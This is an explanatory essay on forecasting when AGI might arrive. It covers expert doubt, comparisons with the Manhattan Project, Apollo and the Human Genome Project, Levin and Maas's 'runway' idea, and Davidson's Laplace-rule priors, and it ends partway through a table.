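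Physicists did not all share the view attributed to Rutherford. When the Associated Press asked American scientists about the speech, several agreed with it, but Ernest Lawrence, who had built a rival accelerator, called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship". Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted explosive nuclear chain reactions in his 1935 Nobel lecture. But Albert Einstein was dismissive in 1934, and in 1936 Niels Bohr thought the goal was becoming more remote as knowledge advanced. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had expected since 1924 that people would use atomic energy, but only after travelling to the Moon.

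### How much expert doubt is worth

Suppose that experts doubt 60 percent of the technical goals that people reach within ten years, and 90 percent of those they do not. Suppose also that, before hearing from any expert, a forecaster gives a particular goal a 20 percent chance of arriving in that time. These figures are invented, but they show how the inference works. Out of 100 such goals, the outcomes would be:

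| | Experts doubt it | Experts do not doubt it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives within ten years | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Does not arrive | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

Experts doubt 84 of the goals, and 12 of those are achieved, so their doubt lowers the forecast from 20 percent to about 14 percent (12/84). The change is small because experts in the example doubt most goals, including most of those that are achieved. Confidence from the same experts would be much more informative. Half of the 16 goals they do not doubt are achieved, so the forecast would rise to 50 percent.

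Expert doubt could raise the forecast only if experts doubted a larger share of the goals that are eventually achieved than of those that are not. If the two percentages were swapped, the estimate would rise to about 27 percent, and Clarke's First Law would be a useful guide. But experts would then be predicting worse than chance, and neither the Wright nor the Rutherford story is evidence of that. As long as experts know anything about their subject, their doubt makes success less likely, even if only slightly.

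How much expert doubt counts depends on the ratio between the two percentages. If experts doubted only 10 percent of the goals that were about to be achieved, instead of 60 percent, their doubt would reduce the forecast to under 3 percent. The stories about Wright and Rutherford cannot settle which ratio is realistic. They show that experts sometimes doubt goals that are later achieved, which hardly anyone denies, but they leave out the doubted inventions that never came.

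Some direct evidence suggests that AI researchers' long-range forecasts contain little information. Yudkowsky cites a survey of 352 researchers who had presented work at two leading conferences in 2015. One group was asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and its combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Another group answered a nearly identical question about every occupation, and its combined answer was 121 years. A commenter on the essay replied that the second group had first answered questions about particular occupations, which may have pushed its final answer later. Even so, a forecast that can almost triple depending on how the question is asked can't be very precise.

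An expert's reasons for doubting a technology can be more useful to forecasters than the doubt itself. In 1934 the Soviet physicist Lev Landau said that using charged particles to release nuclear energy looked like science fiction, but that a reaction which both started with neutrons and released more of them would be enough. This meant his listeners knew which discovery should change their minds. In January 1939 Robert Oppenheimer argued that fission was impossible, but within hours of seeing the signals from a colleague's experiment he was talking about power and bombs. An expert who says only that AGI is fifty years away is much less useful to a forecaster than one who names what is still missing.

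### Birds, brains and existence proofs

Flight also supplies a much better argument that machine intelligence is possible than experts' mistakes do. Birds are heavier than air and they fly, so nobody in 1900 could reasonably have said that physics forbade heavier-than-air flight. Similarly, the human brain is a physical object that thinks, so the laws of nature must allow intelligence. Russell's question about arrangements of atoms relies on the same point, but he was asking about machines that exceed human intelligence, and the brain proves only that matter can reach it.

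Aircraft use propellers and rigid wings instead of flapping, but the Wrights still studied birds. *Brains, Planes, Blimps, and Algorithms*, an essay on the same comparison, recounts how they also helped to develop simple models of lift and tested them in a wind tunnel. They kept the wing and left out the feathers and muscle. People who hope to build machine intelligence without reproducing the brain want to do something similar.

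Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) uses this comparison to argue against the common view that AI must be distant because the brain is complex, efficient and poorly understood. In Kokotajlo's view, evolution would have produced such a brain even if a simpler, less efficient design could do the same work. A brain ten times larger would burn more energy and make birth harder, so natural selection favours ways of saving energy and space that an engineer with a power station does not need. Aircraft were useful even though they never matched birds' energy efficiency.

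Kokotajlo then guessed that flight had been held back by the power-to-weight ratio of engines, and he hired an assistant to collect historical figures. The ratio improved over the nineteenth century, and powered flight arrived at about the time that engines caught up with bird muscle. He concludes that the Wrights flew first because of their skill, but that progress in engines determined the decade in which it happened. The matching milestone for AI would be an artificial neural network as large as a human brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime. He suggests that once computers could support that, the remaining details might take only a few years.

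An objector can still point to something that people have and machines lack, but must also show that AI needs it and that engineers will not find it soon after they have enough computing power. Kokotajlo's example is the ability to learn from little data. He accepts that this ability may be essential for tasks that offer few examples, such as running a company, and that larger networks may not acquire it. He remains unconvinced because he suspects that a critic in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that steering an aircraft was too hard.

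Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence for his milestone and would like to know whether other inventions with a model in nature followed the same course. The comparison is also less exact for brains than for birds, because engineers can measure a muscle and an engine in the same units but have no agreed way to compare the size and training of a neural network with those of a brain. Kokotajlo deliberately leaves "size" and "training" vague. He could also check his choice of variable for flight against an invention that had already happened, which he can't yet do for machine intelligence.

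A more basic objection is that a living example does not prove that people can build a non-living one. The Wrights could test whether a wooden wing produced lift, because lift depends on how air moves past the wing and not on whether the wing is alive. The argument from brains to computers assumes that intelligence likewise depends on something a computer can reproduce. The neuroscientist Romain Brette, in *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, rejects the description of the brain as a programmable "biological computer". If he is right, the brain still proves that matter can think, but not that a computer can. The best evidence that a computer can think would then be computers' own record in mathematics, games and other tasks, which still has gaps.

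A natural example, like any proof that something is possible, does not show when people will achieve it. People watched birds for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. In 1920 the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington suggested that stars shine by fusing hydrogen into helium. The Sun shows that fusion can release energy steadily for billions of years, but no power station yet runs on it.

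## The Manhattan Project, Apollo and the Human Genome Project

Governments have sometimes turned an idea into a working technology within a few years by spending unusually large sums. People who want a government to do this for AI usually cite the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Some add the Human Genome Project, in which researchers from several countries sequenced human DNA. Each programme achieved something nobody had done before, and Apollo and the genome project also met the deadlines their planners had set at the start.

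### What each programme had to do

The Manhattan Project's goal was to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. When it began in 1942, physicists had known about nuclear fission for more than three years and had estimated how much uranium a bomb would need, but they lacked the material. More than 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, so engineers had to separate the rare uranium-235 or make plutonium in reactors. They did both, and it cost far more than the scientific work. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, the production sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford took around 80 percent of the money, while Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, took 4 percent.

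Apollo's goal was to land people on the Moon and bring them home before 1970. Its planners understood rocketry and had a working space agency, but they had no rocket large enough for the trip. When Kennedy proposed the landing to Congress, only one American had been to space, on a fifteen-minute flight.

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 to find the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA. Frederick Sanger had published a practical method for reading short stretches of DNA in 1977, so the remaining problem was to read millions of stretches cheaply and fit them together. The researchers announced in 2003 that they had finished, two years ahead of plan. Their methods could not read about 8 percent of the genome, and nobody published those parts in full until 2022.

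| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Human Genome Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | An atomic bomb | A crewed Moon landing | The sequence of human DNA |
| Known at the start | Fission, and roughly how much uranium a bomb needs | Rocketry, and that a person survives a short flight | How to read short stretches of DNA |
| Main work left | Producing uranium-235 and plutonium, and detonating them | A giant rocket, a lander, and keeping a crew alive | Faster, cheaper reading, and assembly of the pieces |
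| Time taken | 3.5 years | 8 years | 13 years |
| Average cost per year | $4.4 billion (2008 dollars) | $7 billion (2008 dollars) | $0.4 billion (2020 dollars) |
| Share of US GDP | 0.4% at its peak | 0.4% at its peak, or 0.8% for all of NASA | Under 0.01% |

The yearly costs of the Manhattan Project and Apollo come from the Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, as summarised in Live Science's *Obama's Energy Plan Faces Tough Road, History Suggests*. They are averages over all the years of funding, which lasted longer than the durations in the table. Those durations and the genome project's cost are from Levin and Maas.

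Published figures for Apollo's share of the economy differ by a factor of two. Levin and Maas, who rely on the 2009 report, put the Manhattan Project and Apollo each at about 0.4 percent of GDP in their peak years. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, give the same figure for the Manhattan Project but 0.8 percent for Apollo. Their Apollo figure includes all of NASA's spending, including satellites, planetary probes and aircraft research. The two figures agree if Apollo took about half of NASA's budget in those years. The choice between them is partly a matter of judgement, because some of NASA's other work, such as the Gemini flights that tested docking in orbit, also contributed to the Moon landing.

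The method used to convert old costs into modern money makes an even larger difference. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, adjust the bomb's total cost of $2 billion for inflation and get about $30 billion. Levin and Maas take the project's share of GDP in its most expensive year and apply it to 2020, which gives $80 billion for that year alone. Berg and Ho's figures put the same share at $122 billion in 2025. Adjusting for inflation shows roughly what the project's labour and materials would cost now. The GDP share shows how much of the country's income went to the project, and it gives a much bigger number because the American economy has grown far faster than prices. Spending the same share of GDP on AI would therefore cost several times the bomb's inflation-adjusted total.

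On either measure, the genome project was tiny. It cost $400 million a year, one two-hundredth of Levin and Maas's $80 billion, and several countries shared that cost. The project is good evidence that an organised programme can finish a large scientific job, but it doesn't show what emergency spending can do.

### The case for an AGI programme

Advocates of an AGI programme argue that money may already be able to remove the main obstacles. Most of the Manhattan Project's budget went on industrial plants, and much of the cost of an advanced AI model goes on chips, data centres and electricity. Developers have found that models improve fairly steadily as they put more computation into training. A government that spent as freely as the United States did in the 1940s or 1960s could train much larger models years before companies could. The programme would succeed if enough computation produces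 AGI.

Large budgets also let managers pursue several approaches at once, so that one dead end does not stop the programme. In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos learned that plutonium from reactors would start to react too early in the gun-type bomb they had planned for it. They reorganised the laboratory around a different design, which used explosives to crush a ball of plutonium. The problem did not affect the uranium bomb. A project with only enough money to pursue the plutonium gun-type bomb would have had no other design in development.

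Berg and Ho, who wrote their analysis for Epoch AI, calculated how much computation a programme on this scale could buy. They assumed that the United States would spend NASA's peak share of GDP, $244 billion a year, for three years, and then use all the chips together for 100 days to train one model:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 22 billion operations per second per dollar × 100 days (8.64 million seconds) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

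The factor of 0.8 is the share of the budget spent on hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with each year's chips doing 30 percent more computation per dollar than the previous year's. The 0.4 accounts for chips running well below their top speed in practice, and the final 2 is the gain from less precise arithmetic. A second estimate, based on the projected sales of the chipmaker Nvidia, came to about 3 × 10²⁹.

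Berg and Ho estimated that a national programme could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, roughly two years earlier than would otherwise happen. That would be about 10,000 times the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and about 500 times the largest training run known when they wrote, in July 2025. The run would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but they judged that gas-fired plants already planned for 2027 could supply it.

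They also gave reasons to doubt the estimate. A war over Taiwan might prompt a national programme but also cut off its supply of chips. Some of the work also has to happen in order, because developers test their methods in smaller training runs before starting a very large one. Berg and Ho suspect this is partly why GPT-4.5 took OpenAI longer than expected.

Their calculation concerns computation, and they do not claim that 2 × 10²⁹ operations would produce AGI. In 1942 physicists could estimate roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, so the managers knew how much the plants had to produce. There is no agreed figure for how much computation AGI needs, and nobody knows whether any amount would be enough with present methods. The precedents give good reason to think that a government could build the data centres on time, but much less reason to think that the result would be AGI.

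### Who has compared AI with these programmes, and why

Most people who compare AI with these programmes are not trying to show that AGI is achievable. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019) listed the costs of the Apollo program ($144 billion), the Human Genome Project ($2.7 billion) and the LIGO observatory ($1.1 billion), and added that AI was "ready for similar forward leaps". It spoke for two organisations of computing researchers that wanted federal money for research centres, shared data and training, and it did not promise AGI in return. It also warned that there was no substitute for sustained effort, noting that speech recognition had taken four decades of research to become a commercial product. Apollo is an odd example to use in this argument for steady, long-term funding.

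American officials have mostly used the comparison to convey urgency. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Later that year his department announced the Genesis Mission, which connects AI systems to the national laboratories' supercomputers. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) recounts that Rick Stevens, one of the mission's main architects, likened its ambition to Apollo's and its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. But the mission's stated goal is to double scientific productivity within ten years by using AI in research, which it could do without anyone building AGI.

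In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended to Congress a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Berg and Ho). This wording presupposes that a funded programme could obtain AGI, which is the point in dispute.

In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that AGI is close based on the growth of computing power and model capabilities. He uses the atomic bomb instead to predict how governments will behave. In 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about the bomb, and the government formed a committee. Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money. In March 1941, the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored the British report for months before a full-scale effort began that December. Aschenbrenner expects officials to be just as slow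 over AI and then to act suddenly, with a government AGI project under way by 2027 or 2028. He calls this a prediction, not a recommendation, although he argues in the same chapter that such a project is the only sane option.

Chessen and Martell, who want a national AGI programme, object to the Manhattan Project as a model because it was secret, military and aimed at a single use. They think a public, civilian programme like Apollo would win people's trust and spread AI through the economy. They would also fund research into alternatives to the transformer, the design behind current language models, in case another approach works better. Like the Commission, they assume that AGI is achievable and discuss how to organise the effort.

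Apollo is a better model for openness than for spreading a technology. Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* quotes a group of American and British researchers who point out that both programmes served one customer, the government, and did not need firms or households to adopt anything. Energy technologies do need that, and people have generally judged federal energy research after the oil crises of the 1970s less successful than either programme. Having one customer is less of a problem for the narrower question of whether anyone can build AGI at all, because one working system would show that it is possible.

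| Who | Date | Comparison | Purpose | Treats AGI as achievable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gil and Selman | August 2019 | Apollo, Human Genome Project | Research funding | No |
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | Manhattan Project | Forecast of a government project | Yes, and argues for it |
| US-China Commission | November 2024 | Manhattan Project | A programme to acquire AGI | Yes, by assumption |
| Chris Wright | February 2025 | Manhattan Project | Urgency | Not in the phrase he used |
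| Chessen and Martell | April 2025 | Apollo | An open, civilian AGI programme | Yes, by assumption |
| Genesis Mission | Late 2025 | Both | More productive science | No |

### Five differences from the Manhattan Project

Martin and Halina, a historian and a philosopher of science, argue that people who mention the Manhattan Project are relying on its reputation for success. They list five conditions that made the project work and say that AI met none of them as of 2019.

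The most important difference between the Manhattan Project and an attempt to build machine intelligence is that the Manhattan Project began after the basic science had been done. By 1942 it could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, and in Martin and Halina's view it had to add very little. Nobody has a comparable understanding of intelligence. Researchers still cannot explain how animals learn and reason so flexibly about the world, let alone how to make a machine do it. A crash programme in a field whose principles are unknown would therefore be a much riskier investment.

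They somewhat overstate how much physicists knew. When the project began, nobody had run a chain reaction, and the problem with plutonium in 1944 surprised the physicists. But they knew which properties of plutonium mattered and how to measure them, so they found the problem in time to change the design.

People can also build something without a theory of how it works, as AlphaGo's developers did when their program learned to judge Go positions. AI developers may be able to reach AGI in the same way, by training larger systems and seeing what they can do. But they could not plan as the managers of the Manhattan Project did, working backwards from a bomb to the factories it required, because nobody yet knows what components AGI would need.

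Martin and Halina's second difference is that the bomb was a well-defined problem. Enough of the right material explodes when packed into a small enough space, so the project had to work out how to get the material and how to pack it. Everyone at the first test in July 1945 could see that the bomb had worked. Researchers do not agree on how they would recognise AGI, and researchers who study animals have found it just as hard to agree on tests for sophisticated thinking. A definition like Davidson's helps because it specifies what the system must do and at what cost, but checking whether a system meets it would mean trying the system on a very wide range of work. In the meantime, the head of an AGI programme would struggle to say which of two rival approaches was closer to the goal.

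The other three differences are about circumstances. Refugees from Central Europe had brought many of the world's best physicists to the United States in the 1930s, and the war allowed the government to gather them on one project, while AI experts work for competing companies. The Manhattan Project also had extraordinary funding. Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, in 1993, when its expected cost had reached $12 billion. That was about $1.4 billion in 1940s dollars, less than the bomb had cost. Finally, the Manhattan Project's scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first.

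A determined government could change those circumstances. Levin and Maas think the money would be available if leaders understood what AGI could do for them. They note that the United States expects to spend around $16 billion a year for 60 years on the F-35 fighter, which is only an improvement on earlier aircraft. Rivalry with China might create the urgency. But no government can order an understanding of intelligence or a clear test for AGI, and the lack of these is the main argument against a crash programme.

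Martin and Halina suggest the electrical grid as a better comparison. Private companies built it piece by piece, people disagreed about what form it should take, and its effects were large but gradual. If AI develops the same way, no single programme will deliver machine intelligence, and people may never agree on when it arrived.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had made a similar point in 1977, when he told a reporter that the field still needed conceptual breakthroughs. As Muehlhauser quotes him, it needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. He guessed that it would take between five and 500 years. The numbers were a joke, and they vary in the retelling. Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, dates the remark to 1978 and adds two Maxwells and five Faradays, but leaves out the order. The order matters because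 it implies that a large programme would be wasted until somebody had made the discoveries, and that a fairly modest one might be enough afterwards. This view also fits the wide range of McCarthy's forecast, because nobody can schedule the discoveries.

### Runway and surface area

Levin and Maas agree that researchers in 2020 understood intelligence much less well than physicists had understood the nucleus in 1942, but they argue that this could change. Researchers may at some point have made the main theoretical discoveries and stated the remaining questions clearly enough for a programme ten to a hundred times larger than the AI projects of 2020 to finish the work in a few years. Levin and Maas call this stage the runway. The programme would take roughly as long as the bomb or the Moon landing did, on a problem that would otherwise need more than ten years.

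Whether a field has reached the "runway" depends on the problem's "surface area", meaning how far it divides into parts that people can work on at once. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a project would take 12 more years with its present staff. If 3 of those years consist of steps that must be done in order and the other 9 can be divided freely, ten times as many people would finish in 3 + 9/10 years, or about 4. If instead 9 of the years consist of sequential steps, the same people would need 9 + 3/10 years, saving less than three years. Theoretical discoveries tend to be sequential because each may depend on the one before, and adding researchers cannot speed up such steps.

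The work of the Human Genome Project was unusually easy to divide. Laboratories could read different stretches of DNA at the same time, and doubling the number of machines roughly doubled the number of letters read. Money could also readily speed up work on the atomic bomb, because by 1942 the Manhattan Project's managers could assign uranium separation, metallurgy and the shaping of the explosives to different teams.

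Levin and Maas expect that even a lavishly funded bomb project would have failed in 1932, because physicists did not yet know what building a bomb required. James Chadwick discovered the neutron that year, and fission was not discovered until 1938. However many physicists a government hired, it would not have known that it needed a plant to separate uranium.

A clear path to the bomb appeared quickly after the discovery of fission, and little more than two years later the British concluded that a bomb was inevitable. If AI followed the same pattern, the lack of a clear plan in one year would be weak evidence about whether someone might have one three years later. But many fields have waited far longer for a discovery on the scale of fission, and the bomb's history cannot show whether AI is more like those fields or like nuclear physics.

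Levin and Maas describe three ways in which AGI might arrive:

1. *The runway is still ahead.* Researchers need further basic discoveries, perhaps about mechanisms of human thought that nobody has yet identified. After that, a large programme could finish the work.
2. *The field is already on the runway.* The necessary ideas exist, and developers only have to add more computation, data and model size. A rich government could then overtake the companies by spending more.
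3. *There is no runway.* A single cheap discovery is enough, as in the scenario described earlier, so there is never a stage at which a large programme helps.

McCarthy's remark fits the first of these, because the Einsteins he called for are still to come. Anyone who expects an AGI programme to succeed if it starts now has to believe the second. If the second is true, Berg and Ho's calculation matters a great deal, because it shows how quickly a government could supply the missing computation. In the third case, the cost and speed of Apollo have no bearing on AGI.

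In 2020 Levin and Maas thought the first possibility was the most likely. They considered the third unlikely, mainly because of their five engineering precedents. These precedents are weak evidence, since a list of engineering projects will naturally contain few sudden discoveries that made engineering unnecessary.

The idea of a runway explains why the Manhattan Project succeeded and why the same effort would have failed ten years earlier. It is harder to use for prediction, because supporters can attribute a programme's success to the field being on the runway and its failure to starting too soon. Levin and Maas account for the failure of DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative in this second way. To avoid this circularity, observers would need to recognise the runway before anyone spends the money.

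Levin and Maas propose several signs that the runway is close. Researchers would be able to list the separate problems whose solutions would add up to AGI, and to predict how much improvement a given amount of money, data or computing will bring. They would also have more than one way round each likely obstacle, and experiments that give results quickly. Another sign is the behaviour of well-informed people, such as a laboratory suddenly asking for far more money than before. Levin and Maas admit that these signs are vague, but say that if they could state them exactly, it would already be clear how close the runway is.

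## Turning precedents into a probability

Levin and Maas's signs might show that AGI is close, but not how likely it is to arrive by a particular year. Davidson calculated such a probability in 2021 at Open Philanthropy. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field. Once a year she learns how much time, labour and computing power researchers have put into AI, and whether they have built AGI. She hears nothing about chess programs, neural networks or language models. Davidson asked how probable she should consider it, at the start of 2021, that AGI would arrive by the end of 2036.

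His central estimate was 8 percent by 2036, and he thought other reasonable choices could give anything from 1 to 18 percent. He meant the figure as a prior, a starting point that people would raise or lower after looking at AI itself. He picked 2036 to allow comparison with an estimate by Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 had put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at more than 10 percent.

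### Laplace's rule

The calculation starts from a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the sunrise. Suppose an observer knows only that the sun has risen on each of the last N days. Simple counting would make tomorrow's sunrise certain, even after three days. Laplace instead assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the first observation. After N sunrises, the chance of another is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). Counting gives the same answer if the observer first adds two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without. Davidson calls these a virtual success and a virtual failure.

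For AGI, each year of research is a trial. The 64 years from 1957 to 2020 all failed, which makes the chance of success in the next year 1/66 and the chance of failure 65/66. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 0.80

because each denominator cancels the numerator after it. Laplace's rule therefore gives a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

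Davidson thinks this is too high, because the rule has an absurd starting point. It begins with one virtual success and one virtual failure, so the researchers at Dartmouth should have given AGI a 50 percent chance within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten, although ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast. This still makes the estimate too high 64 years later, because under Laplace's rule the only reason to doubt that AGI will come next year is that it has not come yet. A sensible person would already have had doubts before the work began.

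The estimate from Laplace's rule also depends on how the forecaster divides up time, because the rule gives the first trial a 50 percent chance of success however short the trial is. If a trial lasts two years instead of one, the chance of AGI in the first decade falls from 91 to 83 percent, and if it lasts a month, the chance rises to 99 percent.

### A lower starting point

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but adds more virtual failures. With one virtual success and N − 1 virtual failures, the chance of success in the first year, which he calls the first-trial probability, is 1/N. After n real failures there are N + n observations in all and only one success, so the chance for the next year is 1/(N + n).

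The chance of failure next year is then (N + n − 1)/(N + n), and if that year fails, the chance of failure in the year after is (N + n)/(N + n + 1). Multiplying these fractions over m years cancels almost everything, as it did before:

chance of no AGI in the next m years = (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1)

chance of AGI in the next m years = m/(N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2, which gives 16/81, or 20 percent. Davidson prefers an N of 300, which gives 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/379, or 4.2 percent.

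The formula also makes a first-trial probability easier to interpret. The chance of success reaches 50 percent after N − 1 years, so choosing 1/300 implies a 50 percent chance that AGI takes more than 299 years of research and a 25 percent chance that it arrives in the first century.

In this calculation, researchers' long record of failure is much weaker evidence that AGI is far off than people sometimes claim. Sixty-four years of failure lower the yearly chance of success from 1/300 to 1/364, or from 1/1000 to 1/1064 for someone who was more doubtful to begin with. A forecaster who gives AGI only a 1 percent chance by 2036 must have thought it nearly that unlikely before the research began. The failures mainly affect optimistic starting estimates, lowering a yearly chance of 1/2 to 1/66.

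The more virtual successes a forecaster assumes, the less each failure lowers the original estimate. With v virtual successes, the yearly chance after n failures is 1/(N + n/v). If the chance starts at 1/100, a century of failure lowers it to 1/110 with ten virtual successes, 1/200 with one, and 1/1100 with 0.1. Davidson thinks the drop to 1/110 is too small, because a hundred failures in a row would have had a probability of only 37 percent if the yearly chance really were 1/100. He thinks the drop to 1/1100 is too large. He prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1, and when N is 300, the resulting probability varies only from 3.6 to 4.2 percent across that range.

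The starting date makes little difference either, within reason. Counting from 2000, when a computer with roughly the brain's processing power first became affordable, gives 4.8 percent. Counting from 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to save themselves work, gives 0.2 percent, but this assumes that a year of Stone Age farming was as likely to produce AGI as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the years before 1956 amounted to between 139 and 220 trials, and the answer returned to about 3 percent. The result depends almost entirely on the first-trial probability, which he uses historical precedents to estimate.

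### Four reference classes

Davidson looked for classes of past cases that AGI might belong to and worked out the first-trial probability each one suggests. He considers all four arguments fairly weak. The formula gives the chances of AGI by 2036 shown in this table.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of serious scientific fields | Above 1/3000; estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Above 0.5%; 4.2% and 12% | Most |
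| Important technologies that people were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 | Below 8.9%, or below 4.2% | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% | Least |

*Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a supplement to the report, lists examples of scientific fields' goals that research has achieved.

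| Starting point | Achievement | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1895: electrons and the atomic nucleus unknown | 1970: the Standard Model of particle physics | 75 |
| 1930: strong nuclear force unknown | 1945: the atomic bomb | 15 |
| 1789: Lavoisier defines a chemical element | 1871: Mendeleev's periodic table | 82 |
| 1927: role of DNA unknown | 1957: how DNA, RNA and proteins are related | 30 |
| 1927: role of DNA unknown | 2020: fast reading, writing and editing of DNA | 93 |
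| 1900: mostly folk remedies for infections | 1962: most of today's classes of antibiotic | 62 |
| 1900: no controlled powered flight | 1969: the Moon landing and the jumbo jet | 69 |
| 1945: first general-purpose digital computer | 2015: three billion internet users | 70 |
| 1881: first solar panel | 2017: solar supplies 2.6% of the world's electricity | 136 |
| 1880: electrification of the US and Britain begins | 1960: electrification ends | 80 |
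| 1712: first commercial steam engine | 1860: steam supplies 80% of US power | 148 |

The mean is 78 years and the median 75. If AGI took about as long, the first-trial probability would be between 1/100 and 1/50, which give an even chance of success after 99 and 49 years respectively. Someone who thinks AGI resembles the quicker items might choose 1/50, which is Davidson's optimistic estimate.

His conservative estimate is 1/300, and he gives several reasons for setting it low. AGI may be harder than anything on the list. It may also arrive as thousands of specialised systems, in which case covering every human task could take more than a century. Researchers who fix a goal in advance may succeed less often than those who explore freely and keep whatever works. He also picked the examples because they had succeeded, and to correct for this selection bias alone, he divides the probability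 by three, from 1/100 to 1/300. He does not use a larger divisor because fields with no prospects tend to lose their researchers, and because most experts think AGI is feasible. Neither the factor of three nor the final figure comes from a count of failures. He checks 1/300 by noting that it implies a 25 percent chance of success in a century, which feels roughly right to him.

The durations also measure different things. The last four entries (the internet, solar power, electrification and steam) end when a technology is in wide use, and they average 108.5 years. The other seven end with a discovery or a working invention and average 61 years. AGI forecasts concern the first working system, so the shorter average is the better match. But most of the periods don't begin when researchers took up the goal. Nobody in 1895 was trying to write down the Standard Model, and people had tried to fly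 long before 1900. The list is therefore better evidence of how much research can change in a lifetime than of how long scientists take to reach a goal they have set.

One way to check the method is to apply it to the ambitious technologies that people were trying to build in 2020 and see whether the total number of successes it predicts is believable. If ten such projects each began with a first-trial probability of 1/20, the formula would predict three or four transformative technologies within a decade. Davidson assumes that there are ten candidates and expects fewer than 0.5 successes on average in ten years, which he says requires a first-trial probability below 1/100. Expecting fewer than 0.25 would require a value below 1/300. He puts very little trust in these exact numbers.

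For the class of technologies that transformed work and society, he assumes that two such changes have happened in all of history and that they are more likely in years of faster technological progress. This gives a yearly chance for any change of that size. The chance of AGI has to be lower, since the next great change might be something else, and he arrives at an upper limit of 1/130 per year. This class puts a number on the common objection that AGI would change too much to be realistic, but the number is very uncertain because it rests on two cases at most.

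Mathematical conjectures have the best data. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, studied how long notable conjectures stay open, using a sample not chosen for difficulty. It found that an open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. If that rate stayed constant, half would be solved within about 118 years. Davidson still trusts this class least, because he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

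He settled on a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess, "perhaps higher". He did not use a formula to combine the four classes. The 1/300 is the conservative estimate from the scientific fields, and the other classes mainly show that it is not unreasonable. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the model, rightly calls the reference classes one of the model's most important parts. But it misstates his first-trial probability as 4 percent, which is his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036. A first-trial probability of 4 percent, or 1/25, would put that chance at about 15 percent.

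### Counting researchers and computing power

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. In a second version of the model, Davidson defines a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. He uses percentages because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of the work required, and because each extra year of research usually adds less than the one before.

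He assumes that the figure of 1/300 suits a field growing at 4.3 percent a year, the average growth of the American research workforce from 1930 to 2014. AI has grown faster. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers rose by 11.4 percent a year over two decades, and he uses 11 percent for the growth in researchers. At that rate one year contains about two and a half times as many 1 percent steps as a year in a typical field. The 64 failed years therefore count as about 159, and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40:

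40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1) = 40/498, or 8 percent

Faster growth adds past failures as well as future chances, but the future chances matter more here, so the estimate doubles.

The third version defines a trial as a 1 percent increase in the computation used for the largest AI training run so far. In September 2020 the largest run was the one for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10²³ operations and cost about $4.6 million. Davidson expected the price of computation to fall a hundredfold by 2036. He assumed that the most anyone would spend on one run by then was $100 million in a conservative case and $100 billion in an aggressive one. The largest run in 2036 would then use about 2,000 times as much computation as GPT-3's in the conservative case and about 2 million times as much in the aggressive one.

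He still needed a first-trial probability for computation, and he tried four ways of getting one:

| Method | Chance by 2036, conservative spending | Chance by 2036, aggressive spending |
|---|---|---|
| Convert from researcher-years, with one doubling of research worth five doublings of computation | 7% | 13% |
| Even chance of AGI by 10²⁴ operations, an estimate for a human brain up to the age of 30 | 8.9% | 16% |
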